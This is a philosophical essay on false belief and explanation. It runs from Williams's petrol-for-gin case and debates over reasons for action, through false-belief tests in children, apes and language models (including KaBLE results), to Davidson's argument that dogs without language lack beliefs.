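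In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but the omission made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the passage. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had made the passage more moving. Students who had not read it predicted an increase of about the same size. The readers apparently knew no more about what had moved them than the other students did, as one would expect if both groups were relying on common ideas about what makes a story sad.

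These experiments concern judgements and feelings, and Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't show how often people are mistaken about why they act. But they make it hard to claim that a sincere answer settles which reason someone acted on. To check a shopper's answer, we would have to send her back to the table without her belief that the right-most pair was the best and see whether she still took it. Nobody can do this with a shopper, but in 2026 researchers tried something similar with a language model, editing the text and running the model again from a chosen point.

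## Petrol taken for gin: explaining an action by a false belief

A shopper who took the right-most stockings because she judged them the best acted on a false belief, since all the pairs were identical. The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1979) described another such mistake in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in a bottle is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it.

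Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol. It is more natural to say that he has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he has. But if he does drink it, we can explain why in the same way as if it had been gin. He wanted a gin and tonic and believed that this would be one. Williams held that the form of the explanation cannot depend on whether the belief is true.

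Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, although he acts rationally relative to his false belief that it is gin. On Williams's account, people have a reason to do something only if it would serve some motive of theirs, such as a desire, a loyalty or a project. A desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action will help satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on his false belief. His desire for gin does not, but drinking from this bottle will not satisfy it.

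### What the belief explains

Suppose a man drinks petrol that he takes for gin. What we cite in an explanation has to be true, so we can't say "He drank it because it was gin", but we can say "He drank it because he believed that it was gin". His belief can explain his mistake only because a belief report can be true when the belief is false. If "he believed that it was gin" implied that it was gin, as the factive "he knew that it was gin" does, it would be false here and could not explain why he drank it.

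The explanation also depends on how the man thought of the liquid. He believed of the petrol in his glass that it would go well with tonic, but he would never have said, "Petrol goes well with tonic." Similarly, he drank the liquid intentionally but did not intentionally drink petrol, just as Davidson's man did not intentionally alert the prowler.

In *Having False Reasons*, Comesaña and McGrath compare two men, Bernie and Ernie, who each order a gin and tonic. The bartender gives Ernie what he ordered but gives Bernie a glass of petrol and tonic that looks like gin and tonic. Both men reach for their glasses because they believe there is gin in them, and an observer who knew only what the men wanted and believed could predict both movements. But to explain why Ernie enjoys his drink and Bernie spits his out, we have to mention what was in the glasses.

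Alvarez (2013) argues in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* that "Bernie's believing that it was gin explains why he drank it" cites a fact rather than a mental state. The phrase "Bernie's believing that it was gin" can refer either to a state he is in or to the fact that he believes it. In an explanation it refers to the fact, because we can always replace it with "the fact that he believed that it was gin". We may call this a psychological fact, just as we call someone's being diabetic a medical fact, but that does not make it a mental state.

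Someone who thinks that reasons are causes can accept this and say that the fact implies that there is a mental state, which causes the action. Alvarez replies that this gives up the bold claim that the reasons themselves are causes. It leaves Davidson's argument about the man with two reasons intact, since the state connected with one reason may have caused the action while the state connected with the other did not.

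Explanations of actions do not always mention beliefs. In Alvarez's example, a woman waters her garden in the evening because daytime watering wastes water. She must be aware that water evaporates quickly in sunshine, or this could not be why she waits. Some philosophers therefore think that the explanation is short for one about what she knows or believes. Jonathan Dancy suggested instead that her awareness may be an "enabling condition": it must hold for the fact about water to explain what she does, but it is not part of the explanation. Either account might work for the gardener and for Ernie. Most philosophers think that the explanation of Bernie's action has to mention his belief, because it is not a fact that his glass contains gin.

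### What was his reason?

People can agree that Bernie drank the petrol because he believed it was gin and still disagree about what his reason was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that explain an action from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on. In its example, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. The fact that Othello believes this explains the killing, but when he decides to kill her, he is thinking about her supposed infidelity, not about his belief.

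Philosophers have given three main answers to the question about motivating reasons:

| View | Bernie's reason | Ernie's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons are mental states | His believing that it was gin | His believing that it was gin |
| Dancy | That it was gin | That it was gin |
| Alvarez | None, only an apparent reason | That it was gin |

The view that reasons are mental states was dominant until about 2000, largely because of Davidson. It explains Bernie's and Ernie's actions in the same way, because they have the same beliefs and desires, although their drinks differ. It also explains why a fact cannot motivate people who are unaware of it. If Ernie thought that his glass contained water, the fact that it contained gin would not motivate him to drink.

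But people rarely treat their own beliefs as reasons. Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, imagines a woman who calls the police because she believes that someone is constantly following her. She would say her reason is that someone is following her. A man with the same belief might instead go to a doctor because he suspects the belief is a symptom of paranoia, and in his case the reason is that he believes it. If reasons are always mental states, we can't distinguish their reasons in this way.

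Dancy also argues that, because it must be possible to act for a good reason, whatever motivates people must be the kind of thing that could count in favour of what they do. For Dancy, what counts in favour of Ernie's drinking is that his glass contains gin, not a state of his mind. Defenders of mental states reply that a state can correspond to a good reason by having the right content. But if the content is what motivates Ernie, his reason is that the glass contains gin, as Dancy says.

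Dancy (2011), in *Acting in Ignorance*, holds that p can be the reason for which someone acts even when p is false. He concludes that Bernie's reason was also that the drink was gin. This matches the explanation Bernie would give before tasting it. On this view, both men have the same reason, and that reason is not a state of mind.

But "He did it because it was gin, though it was not" sounds like a contradiction, whereas "He believed that it was gin, though it was not" is ordinary. The American philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1975 that sentences of the form "His reason was that p, but not p" are inconsistent too. Someone who thinks that reasons are mental states can reject such sentences and say that Bernie drank because he believed that it was gin.

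In *Practical Reality* (2000), Dancy accepted that explanations by reasons can cite something false. Few philosophers find this palatable, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Reasons*, and Dancy withdrew it in 2014. On his new view, the explanation is that Bernie did it *for the reason that* it was gin. Like a belief report, this statement can be true even though its last part, "it was gin", is false. Dancy can therefore reject "He did it because it was gin, though it was not" and still accept "His reason was that it was gin, though it was not". Alvarez finds a sentence like the second only marginally less paradoxical. Constantine Sandis thinks Dancy's original mistake was to assume that the reasons people act for explain their actions. Without that assumption, Bernie's reason can be false while the explanation of his action cites only truths.

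Alvarez holds that a falsehood cannot be a reason at all, so Bernie acted on something that only appeared to be one. She compares reasons with evidence. Suppose the police arrest a man because they think a witness saw him near the scene of a crime, but the witness actually saw someone else. What they took for evidence against him is not even weak evidence. Alvarez rejects the reply that a false reason is still a reason, only a bad one, as a blunt knife is a bad knife. She thinks it is more like a forged Chagall, which is not a Chagall at all.

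Comesaña and McGrath object that Bernie is just as rational as Ernie. In their view, people act rationally only if they act for reasons that make the action reasonable, so Bernie must have such a reason. He has some true reasons, such as that the bartender said it was a gin and tonic. But Ernie has these too, along with the fact that his glass contains gin, which would seem to make him more rational than Bernie. In *A Plea for Falsehoods*, Comesaña argues more generally that if we can rationally believe falsehoods, those falsehoods can also make our actions rational.

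Alvarez can reply that acting rationally requires only real or apparent reasons, so the two men are equally rational. This answers the objection, but Bernie's apparent reason then makes his action rational in exactly the way that Ernie's real reason does, which brings her view close to Dancy's. Hyman (2011), in *Acting for Reasons*, suggests why both views are attractive. We may think of a reason as a premise that someone reasons from, which can be false, or as a fact that guides someone, and no fact about gin in the glass guided Bernie. If both ideas are legitimate, Bernie had a reason in the first sense but not in the second. His example does not settle whether one of them is the central idea of a reason.

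### The skater who was right by luck

Hyman thinks a fact can guide people only if they know it. If someone bets on a horse called Pegasus on a hunch, and Pegasus wins, the fact that Pegasus would win did not guide the bet.

Hornsby argues for the same condition using an example of a more careful believer. A normally reliable friend tells Edmund that the ice in the middle of a pond is dangerously thin, so Edmund skates near the edge. The friend has no idea whether the ice is thin and only wants to keep Edmund away from the middle, but the ice there is in fact thin.

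Edmund keeps to the edge because a friend told him that the ice in the middle is thin, and he believes it. The ice is in fact thin, which is a good reason to keep to the edge. But Hornsby denies that Edmund keeps to the edge because the ice is thin, since the ice's actual state did not influence him. If the ice had been thick, his friend could have told him the same thing, and he would have skated in the same place. Another skater, Edna, knows that the ice is thin and keeps to the edge because it is. Hornsby concludes that the fact that the ice is thin can explain why someone keeps to the edge only if that person knows it.

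She does not want to replace explanations by belief. On her account, if people act because they believe that p, then one of two things is true:

- They act because they know that p, and therefore because p.
- They act because they merely believe that p.

Edna fits the first description, and Edmund and Bernie fit the second. Hornsby agrees with Dancy that people like Bernie act for a reason, even if there was no reason to do what they did. But she thinks we understand such cases only because we understand how facts can be reasons. We see why Bernie's belief made him drink because we see that gin in the glass would have been a reason to drink it for someone who wanted gin.

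Defenders of belief explanations can reply that the same belief keeps both skaters at the edge, and that whether it amounts to knowledge is a separate matter. Hornsby answers that Edna is keeping to the edge because the ice is thin, and that doing this requires knowledge. The defenders can accept this and say they only wanted to explain why Edna is at the edge.

Knowledge may still help to explain what Edna does later. Hornsby mentions examples by Timothy Williamson in which what an agent knows gives a more powerful explanation than what the agent believes. Suppose Edna has seen cracks in the ice, and someone tells both skaters that Edmund's friend made up his warning. Edmund may then skate to the middle, but Edna will stay at the edge. To explain why she is still there an hour later, it helps to say that she knew the ice was thin. A defender of belief explanations can account for this too,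 by adding that Edna believes she saw the cracks. So the example shows that the explanation must cite more than one of her beliefs, but not that belief explanations fail.

Other philosophers agree that the fact must be connected with the belief but deny that the connection has to be knowledge. Dustin Locke (2015) uses the well-known example of a man driving through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. By luck, he looks at the one real barn and drives towards it. Many philosophers say he does not know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Locke thinks the fact that it is a barn may still guide him. This seems plausible, because the driver got his belief by seeing the barn, whereas the ice had nothing to do with how Edmund got his. If Locke is right, Edmund's case shows that a lucky true belief is not always enough, but it does not show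 that knowledge is required.

### Explaining, justifying and excusing

An action can have a good explanation without being justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Reasons for Action* describes an imaginary man, Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he mistakenly thinks that this will achieve some indefensible end. The reasons he took himself to have explain what he is doing, but they do not justify it, because his belief is false and his aim is bad.

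Bernie's aim was harmless, so it is less clear what to say about him. Anyone who knew what was in his glass would have told him not to drink it. But the bartender had told him it was gin, and he had no way of knowing otherwise. Judith Thomson described a similar case in 1990. You come home and flip the light switch, and by an extraordinary coincidence this causes a flash of lightning in your neighbour's house, which burns him badly. Thomson thought you ought not to flip the switch. Many people find this hard to accept, because nobody could have foreseen the harm. Some philosophers therefore distinguish what you ought to do given all the facts from what you ought to do given what you know or believe. On this view, Bernie ought not to have drunk the petrol given all the facts, but it was reasonable to drink it given what he believed.

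We excuse someone when we accept that their action was wrong, or at least harmful, but deny that they are to blame. Whether a false belief excuses an action depends partly on how the person came to have it. Suppose that two hosts each give a guest petrol from a gin bottle. One bought the bottle sealed from a shop. The other filled it with petrol himself last summer, forgot about it, and ignored the smell when he poured the drink. Each host's belief that the petrol was gin explains his action equally well. But we would excuse the host who bought the bottle and blame the one who filled it, because ordinary care would have prevented his mistake.

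A carefully formed belief does not always excuse an action. Better evidence than Iago's word would not have excused Othello, because killing Desdemona would have been wrong even if she had been unfaithful. By contrast, the host who bought a sealed bottle would have done nothing wrong if it had contained gin.

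## The moved chocolate: testing who understands false belief

An observer who doesn't know that people have beliefs can still predict that Ernie will drink from his glass. Ernie wants gin, his glass contains gin, and people usually go to where the thing they want is. This rule fails for Bernie, who wants gin but reaches for petrol. So to find out whether someone understands that people act on their beliefs, we have to ask them about a person whose belief is false.

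Philosophers made this point in 1978 in reply to the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff. The two had asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", an ability to attribute mental states to others and predict what they will do. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a man with a problem, such as bananas out of his reach, and let her choose between photographs. She usually chose the one that showed a solution. But the man was right about his situation, so Sarah could have chosen a good way to get the bananas without considering what he believed.

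Three of the philosophers who commented on the paper, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, each suggested testing for an understanding of false belief instead. Harman imagined a chimpanzee who sees another chimpanzee watch a banana go into one of two pots. While the other is distracted, someone moves the banana to the second pot. If the first chimpanzee expects the other to reach into the original pot, it seems to understand that a belief can be mistaken. Dennett pointed out that young children show this understanding when they watch Punch and Judy. They squeal with delight when Punch gets ready to throw a box over a cliff, because they saw Judy climb out while his back was turned and they know he thinks she is still inside.

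*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) makes the same point with a programming language for modelling how people reason about each other. A box has a candy label but contains a pencil, and the program must predict what a friend who goes by the label will guess is inside. The full language has a command, "thinks", which gives the friend a separate record of the contents that can differ from the program's own, so the program predicts that the friend will guess candy. In a reduced version without "thinks", the closest command is "knows", which refers to the program's own record, so the program predicts a pencil. If the box contained candy, the two versions would both predict candy.

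A false-belief case alone is not a good test, because a subject who always picks the object's old location would pass. Experimenters therefore often add a case in which the person sees the object move.

### Maxi and Sally

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the philosophers' suggestion into a test for children. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses part of it for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate. The experimenter acted this out with a doll and asked each child where Maxi would look. Children heard two such stories and passed if they chose the right place in both.

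In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a simpler version with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. The researchers gave the test to autistic children, children with Down's syndrome and typically developing preschoolers.

| Study | Children | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wimmer and Perner | Aged 3 to 4 | 0% |
| Wimmer and Perner | Aged 4 to 6 | 57% |
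| Wimmer and Perner | Aged 6 to 9 | 86% |
| Baron-Cohen and colleagues | 27 preschoolers, average age about 4½ | 23 (85%) |
| Baron-Cohen and colleagues | 14 with Down's syndrome, average age about 11 | 12 (86%) |
| Baron-Cohen and colleagues | 20 autistic, average age about 12 | 4 (20%) |

All the children in the 1985 study could say where the marble really was and where Sally had put it, so those who failed had not lost track of the story. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was. They had a higher average mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, so a general learning difficulty is unlikely to explain their failure. Later studies found that autistic children with better language skills often pass.

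Many studies have found this change with age. Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies in 2001 and found that children well under three and a half usually give the wrong answer, while most children over four give the right one. The younger children do worse than they would by guessing, because they usually choose the object's actual location.

It is less clear why they do so. They may not understand that Maxi can be wrong. But "Where will Maxi look?" could also sound to a three-year-old like a request to help him find his chocolate, in which case the green cupboard is a good answer. Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie reported in 1991 that more three-year-olds passed if the experimenter asked where the person would look *first*. Or a child may know what Maxi thinks but find it hard to resist pointing to where the chocolate is. Some psychologists therefore looked for tests in which children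 don't have to answer a question.

### Watching where infants and apes look

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published such a test in 2005. Infants aged 15 months watched a woman put a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy then moved to the other box while she could not see it. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. In those versions, they looked longer when the woman reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had last seen it. If she had seen the toy move, the pattern reversed. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants already expect people to act on their beliefs, whether true or false.

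Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a similar test on chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in 2016. The apes watched films in which a person in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man goes away to fetch a stick, and while he is gone the attacker changes haystacks and then runs off. An eye tracker showed that, as the man returned, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen his attacker. The apes knew that both haystacks were empty, so they were not just looking at where the attacker was. Apes had failed earlier tests in which they had to choose a container.

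A subject could get all of this right by using a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", which refers to what people have seen but not to what they believe. To exclude this rule, Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) let some 18-month-old infants try on an ordinary blindfold and others a trick one that they could see through. All of them then watched an object move while a woman wore a blindfold. Only the infants who had worn the ordinary blindfold looked where she would wrongly expect the object to be. Kano and colleagues found something similar in 2019 with apes and a see-through screen. The rule about seeing can be extended to cover these cases, but a subject who can work out from their own experience whether another person could see is using more than a fixed rule about faces and objects.

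Other laboratories have often failed to repeat the infant results. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues gave adults, who certainly understand false beliefs, several of the tests that measure where people look in anticipation. Most of the original findings did not reappear. Baillargeon and others replied that many of the failed replications had changed the procedure in ways that matter to infants, and that the positive results come from many different methods. Sceptics answer that an ability has not been shown to exist if it disappears when a film is changed slightly. Cecilia Heyes has also argued that infants and apes could look where they do because of colours, movements and memory, without thinking about minds.

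In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed a compromise. They suggested that people have a fast system from early on that tracks where someone last encountered an object, and only later develop a slower one that represents beliefs as beliefs. The fast system should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is rather than where it is. In 2013, Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this with an object that was red on one side and blue on the other, so that someone who had seen only one side at a time might take it for two objects, much as the astronomer took Venus for two stars. Adults and children looked to the right place when the mistake was about location but not when it was about identity, although older children and adults could answer correctly in words. If the proposal is right, an infant or ape could cope with truth-independence in simple cases without grasping that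 it matters how a person thinks of an object. Baillargeon and her colleagues reject the division between the two systems, and the failed replications make the dispute hard to settle.

### Stories for language models

The story of Maxi is text, so it is easy to give to a language model. Michal Kosinski tested models on forty new stories, so that they could not have memorized them from their training data. A research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

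Tomer Ullman (2023) showed that such a success can easily be misleading. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the woman who finds it wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the original version, but in this one it still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. This mistake is the opposite of a three-year-old's, because the model attributed a false belief to someone who could see the truth.

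Models can also recognize the test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) quotes a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, in which the model calls a story "a classic false belief task" and then answers incorrectly. The paper argues that the story's difference from the familiar type becomes obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. It offers this explanation instead of concluding that the model had matched the story to a familiar type without following it.

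Two papers on smaller models support the philosophers' argument for using false beliefs. All the models in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) did best when the character in the story had the same information as the observer. Pythia 12b was about as accurate as Olmo2 13b when the character's belief was true, but not when it was false. A test with only true beliefs would have missed this difference. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 models, notes that researchers still disagree about whether a test designed for children measures the same thing in a language model.

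Some larger models now do better than people. In one task, taken from a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, someone leaves an object in a blue container and it ends up in a red one while she is away. The subject estimates how likely she is to look in each container. Adults who know where the object went tend to let that knowledge affect their estimates, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. According to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 did not show this bias and gave the blue container a probability of about 100% in every condition. The older GPT-4o gave it about 77% when the story revealed where the object was and 43% when it did not, which is the reverse of the human bias.

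These results depend on the task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models can give someone a belief by planning and acting. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human participants, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 18 points below them. People outscored models in *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* (2026), which reran a benchmark about who knows what in a conversation. The rerun used 174 of the original 870 question sets, another language model graded the answers, and the human scores came from the graduate students who took the original test.

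### "Do I believe that?"

In Maxi's story, the subject has to work out what Maxi believes from what Maxi has seen. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced KaBLE, a test in which the speaker states the belief directly. Their larger study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, tested 24 models on 13,000 KaBLE questions. They made the questions by putting each of 1,000 sentences about subjects such as history and medicine into 13 kinds of question. Half the sentences were true, and half had been altered to make them false.

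In one kind of question, a user says he believes something and asks whether he believes it. For example, he says he believes that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis, then asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The model can choose yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true, because he has just said that he holds it.

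Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Picking one of the three options at random would give about 33%, so DeepSeek R1 was not guessing. Like the three-year-olds, it answered according to the facts instead of the person's belief.

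Nguyen and Salim repeated this part of KaBLE in August 2026 with ten models whose weights are public. Their paper, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You*, includes a chain of thought that shows how the mistake happens. In this example, which uses "I suppose" instead of "I believe", the user says he supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and asks whether he supposes this. Gemma 3 12B wrote, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It pointed out that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, and answered no. Its history was correct, but the user had asked only whether he supposed this.

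A true belief would have hidden this confusion. If the speaker believes that p and p is true, the answer to both "Does the speaker believe that p?" and "Is p true?" is yes, so a model that answers the second question instead of the first still gets full marks.

### Why "I" is harder than "Mary"

The models were much better at recognizing false beliefs when the believer was someone other than the user. On average, newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) recognized 95% of false beliefs attributed to people like James or Mary, but only 62.6% of those the user expressed in the first person. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a Nature Asia press release about the study, gives figures for how much less likely the models were to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. For first-person beliefs, the reduction was 34.3% in newer models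 and 38.6% in older ones. For third-person beliefs, it was 1.6% in newer models and 15.5% in older ones.

Given these numbers, the newer models probably have some way to represent a false belief. The difference probably has to do with how people use the two sentences. Someone who says "I believe that the shop is open" is usually making a cautious claim about the shop, so "No, it closed at five" is a natural reply. Someone who says "Mary believes that the shop is open" has not claimed that it is open, so the reply may well be about Mary.

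Models respond to whether a speaker is asserting what they say. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences like Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The models accepted such a sentence much more often if the speaker was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. The increase was 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering. But their judgements about other speakers did not match what they said they would assert in the same situation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about these sentences and do not work out what the speaker must believe.

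Training could have a similar effect, because companies train models to correct users' mistakes. A user who says "I believe that p" may be about to act on p, whereas a report about Mary often comes from someone who knows she is wrong. Both explanations are plausible, but KaBLE was not designed to distinguish between them.

### Correcting or misreading?

A model that answers no may have understood the question and be correcting the user. James Zou, who co-wrote the KaBLE study, describes what looks like such a case in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth without acknowledging his belief. This reply is unhelpful, but it doesn't misstate what he believes.

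The multiple-choice questions are different, because "no" is a false answer to them. In Nguyen and Salim's version, the model can write freely before it gives the letter of its answer, so it could explain that the claim is wrong and still choose yes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré says a system should register what the speaker believes before it checks the facts.

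Nguyen and Salim tested the objection more directly by adding a line to the question. In one version they told the models that they must check the facts before answering "about the user's stated belief", in another that they might, and in a third that fact-checking was not their job. The table shows the average accuracy for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Added instruction | True claims | False claims |
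|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| Must check facts | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| May check facts | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Not your job to check facts | 94.5% | 80.7% |

The last instruction seems to have helped mostly by discouraging the check, rather than by making clear that the question was about the user. The other two instructions also mention the user's stated belief, and accuracy on false claims was much lower with them. Nguyen and Salim call the original mistake "task confusion" and conclude that the models have the ability but apply it to the wrong task. This is a reasonable reading, although a gap of about 14 points between true and false claims remained even with the best instruction.

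The results for other verbs fit the idea that the models were correcting the user. With "I seriously doubt that p", accuracy was about 14 points lower for true claims than for false ones. Since doubting a true claim is a mistake, the models were less likely to confirm the user's attitude when the user was wrong.

Not every "no" in these experiments is clearly a mistake. The largest gap, 50 points, was for "I vaguely remember that p", and Nguyen and Salim count "yes" as the only right answer there too. But "remember" is usually factive, so when p is false the user only thinks he remembers it. The KaBLE study has a similar problem with the question "Do I *really* believe that?", which lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. In ordinary conversation, a speaker who adds "really" to this question invites the listener to doubt what he has said about himself.

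A newer model can do worse than an older one. Without extra instructions, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from 2026, confirmed only about a third of the false beliefs stated with "I believe", while the older Gemma 3 27B confirmed over 90%. When told that fact-checking was not its job, Qwen confirmed 96%. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' closed models, which may behave differently. GPT-4o's score is a poor guide to them because it dates from 2024.

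A high score on these questions, however, would be little evidence that a model can work out what someone believes. The user states his belief in the same words he uses in the question, so a program that answered yes whenever the two sentences matched would score 100%. KaBLE can show that the truth of p interferes with an answer about belief, but we need stories like Maxi's to test whether a model can work out the belief itself.

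### Attributing beliefs and having them

Passing or failing any of these tests does not settle whether the subject itself has beliefs. A three-year-old who points to the green cupboard either does not understand what Maxi believes or cannot show that she does, but she certainly has a belief about the chocolate. She points there because she saw Maxi's mother put it there. The program with the "thinks" command correctly predicts that the friend will guess candy, but few people would conclude from this that it believes anything about the friend or the box.

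## The dog at the wrong tree: beliefs without language

A three-year-old who points to the green cupboard can also say that the chocolate is there. A dog can't say where anything is, but people readily attribute beliefs to dogs too. In an example the American philosopher Norman Malcolm gave in the 1970s, a dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Someone watching would say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak tree," and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

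The watcher's report can be true even though the cat is in the maple, so its truth does not depend on whether the dog's belief is true. It also explains why the dog is barking, just as Bernie's false belief explained why he drank petrol. It is less clear that the report is opaque, and Davidson began his case against taking it literally with this question.

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and again in "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs. He gave at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think", a title he admitted was tendentious, though he saw no reason to be less kind to animals on that account. The 1982 essay, which he included in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), discusses Malcolm's dog. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

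1. A belief report has a definite content only if something settles which descriptions of a thing we may substitute in it. Nothing seems to settle this for the dog and the oak.
2. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others, and we have no idea how to find the others in a dog.
3. A creature can have beliefs only if it can be surprised, and surprise requires the concept of a belief that may be false.
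4. A creature can have the concept of a belief only if it has language.
5. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson thought that the points about substitution and about needing many beliefs suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". He relied on steps 3 and 4 to conclude that there can't be any.

### The oldest tree in sight

Suppose the oak is the oldest tree nearby. Does the dog believe that the cat is in the oldest tree? If the cat also went up this oak last time, does the dog think the cat has gone up the same tree again? Davidson found it hard to make sense of these questions. The astronomer could tell us that he expects to see Hesperus tonight and not Phosphorus, but the dog can't tell us which descriptions of the oak it accepts. Davidson concluded that we seem unable to distinguish between quite different things the dog might believe.

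One reply is that the report is de re, like the report that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy. We say of the oak that the dog thinks the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson answered that the believer must still have some way of picking the object out. He doubted that any description would suit a dog, because a dog could hardly think of the oak as a tree without knowing a good deal about trees. But the dog runs to the oak and barks at its trunk, so it does pick the oak out, perhaps by its position or smell. To explain why this isn't enough, Davidson needs his claim that one belief requires many others.

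We can also answer some of his questions by observing the dog's behaviour. Suppose the cat escapes up the oak every morning for a week. If the dog runs to the oak on the eighth morning before the cat has moved, it evidently remembers the oak as the place where the cat goes. We could reward the dog for going to the oldest of several trees. If it learned to do this only when the oldest tree was also the largest, we would have good reason to deny that it thinks of the oak as the oldest.

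There is a limit to what such tests can settle. Perhaps nothing could show whether the dog thinks that there is a cat in the oak or that there is something up there to chase. Its belief would then be less specific than any English sentence we could use to report it. But Davidson can't reject the belief just because its content is indefinite, since he thought that human beliefs are indefinite too. In his view, nothing may settle whether the man who squeezes a "hippopotamus" for breakfast has strange beliefs or a strange vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared rival interpretations of a speaker to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers but record the same pattern. He could reply that a dog's behaviour has too little pattern to record, but that would make the difference between dogs and humans one of degree.

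### One belief needs many

According to Davidson, a creature that believes something about a tree must have many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. No particular one of these is required, but if the creature had few such beliefs, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. The same is true of wondering whether the cat is in the tree, or hoping that it is.

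This is a good reason to doubt that the dog has our concept of a tree. It might have a cruder one, of tall things that cats can climb and dogs can't. A belief involving that concept would require fewer other beliefs, and we could test for many of them by watching the dog. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that animals can have reasons for acting even if those reasons are bound to certain contexts. For example, a dog might use its knowledge of where cats hide only when it is chasing one. Davidson would probably say that such knowledge is too isolated to count as belief. But his point about trees shows only that we attribute too much to the dog when we use the word "tree", and the dog may still believe something that we have no exact word for.

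The best evidence for the watcher's view is that we can explain, and sometimes predict, what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Davidson granted this, and he granted that we have no general alternative. But he thought that someone could be justified in giving such an explanation and still be wrong. A person who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might say that a missile wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that it can do so by turning left. Davidson said he knew better, because the people who built the missile had the desire and the beliefs. (Dennett holds, by contrast, that anything we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs.)

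No engineer built the dog, so we can't explain its behaviour by someone else's beliefs. Davidson admitted that we often have no better way to explain an animal's behaviour than by attributing beliefs to it, and that many animals behave far more like us than missiles do. To show that animals have no beliefs, he had to find something that belief requires and only language can supply.

### Surprise

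Davidson's argument begins with surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. A loud bang could startle him whatever he believed, but to be surprised about the coin he has to notice that what he believed differs from what he found. He then believes that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson claimed that having any belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have that stock without being open to surprises of this kind. If he is right, every believer must understand that believing something does not make it true.

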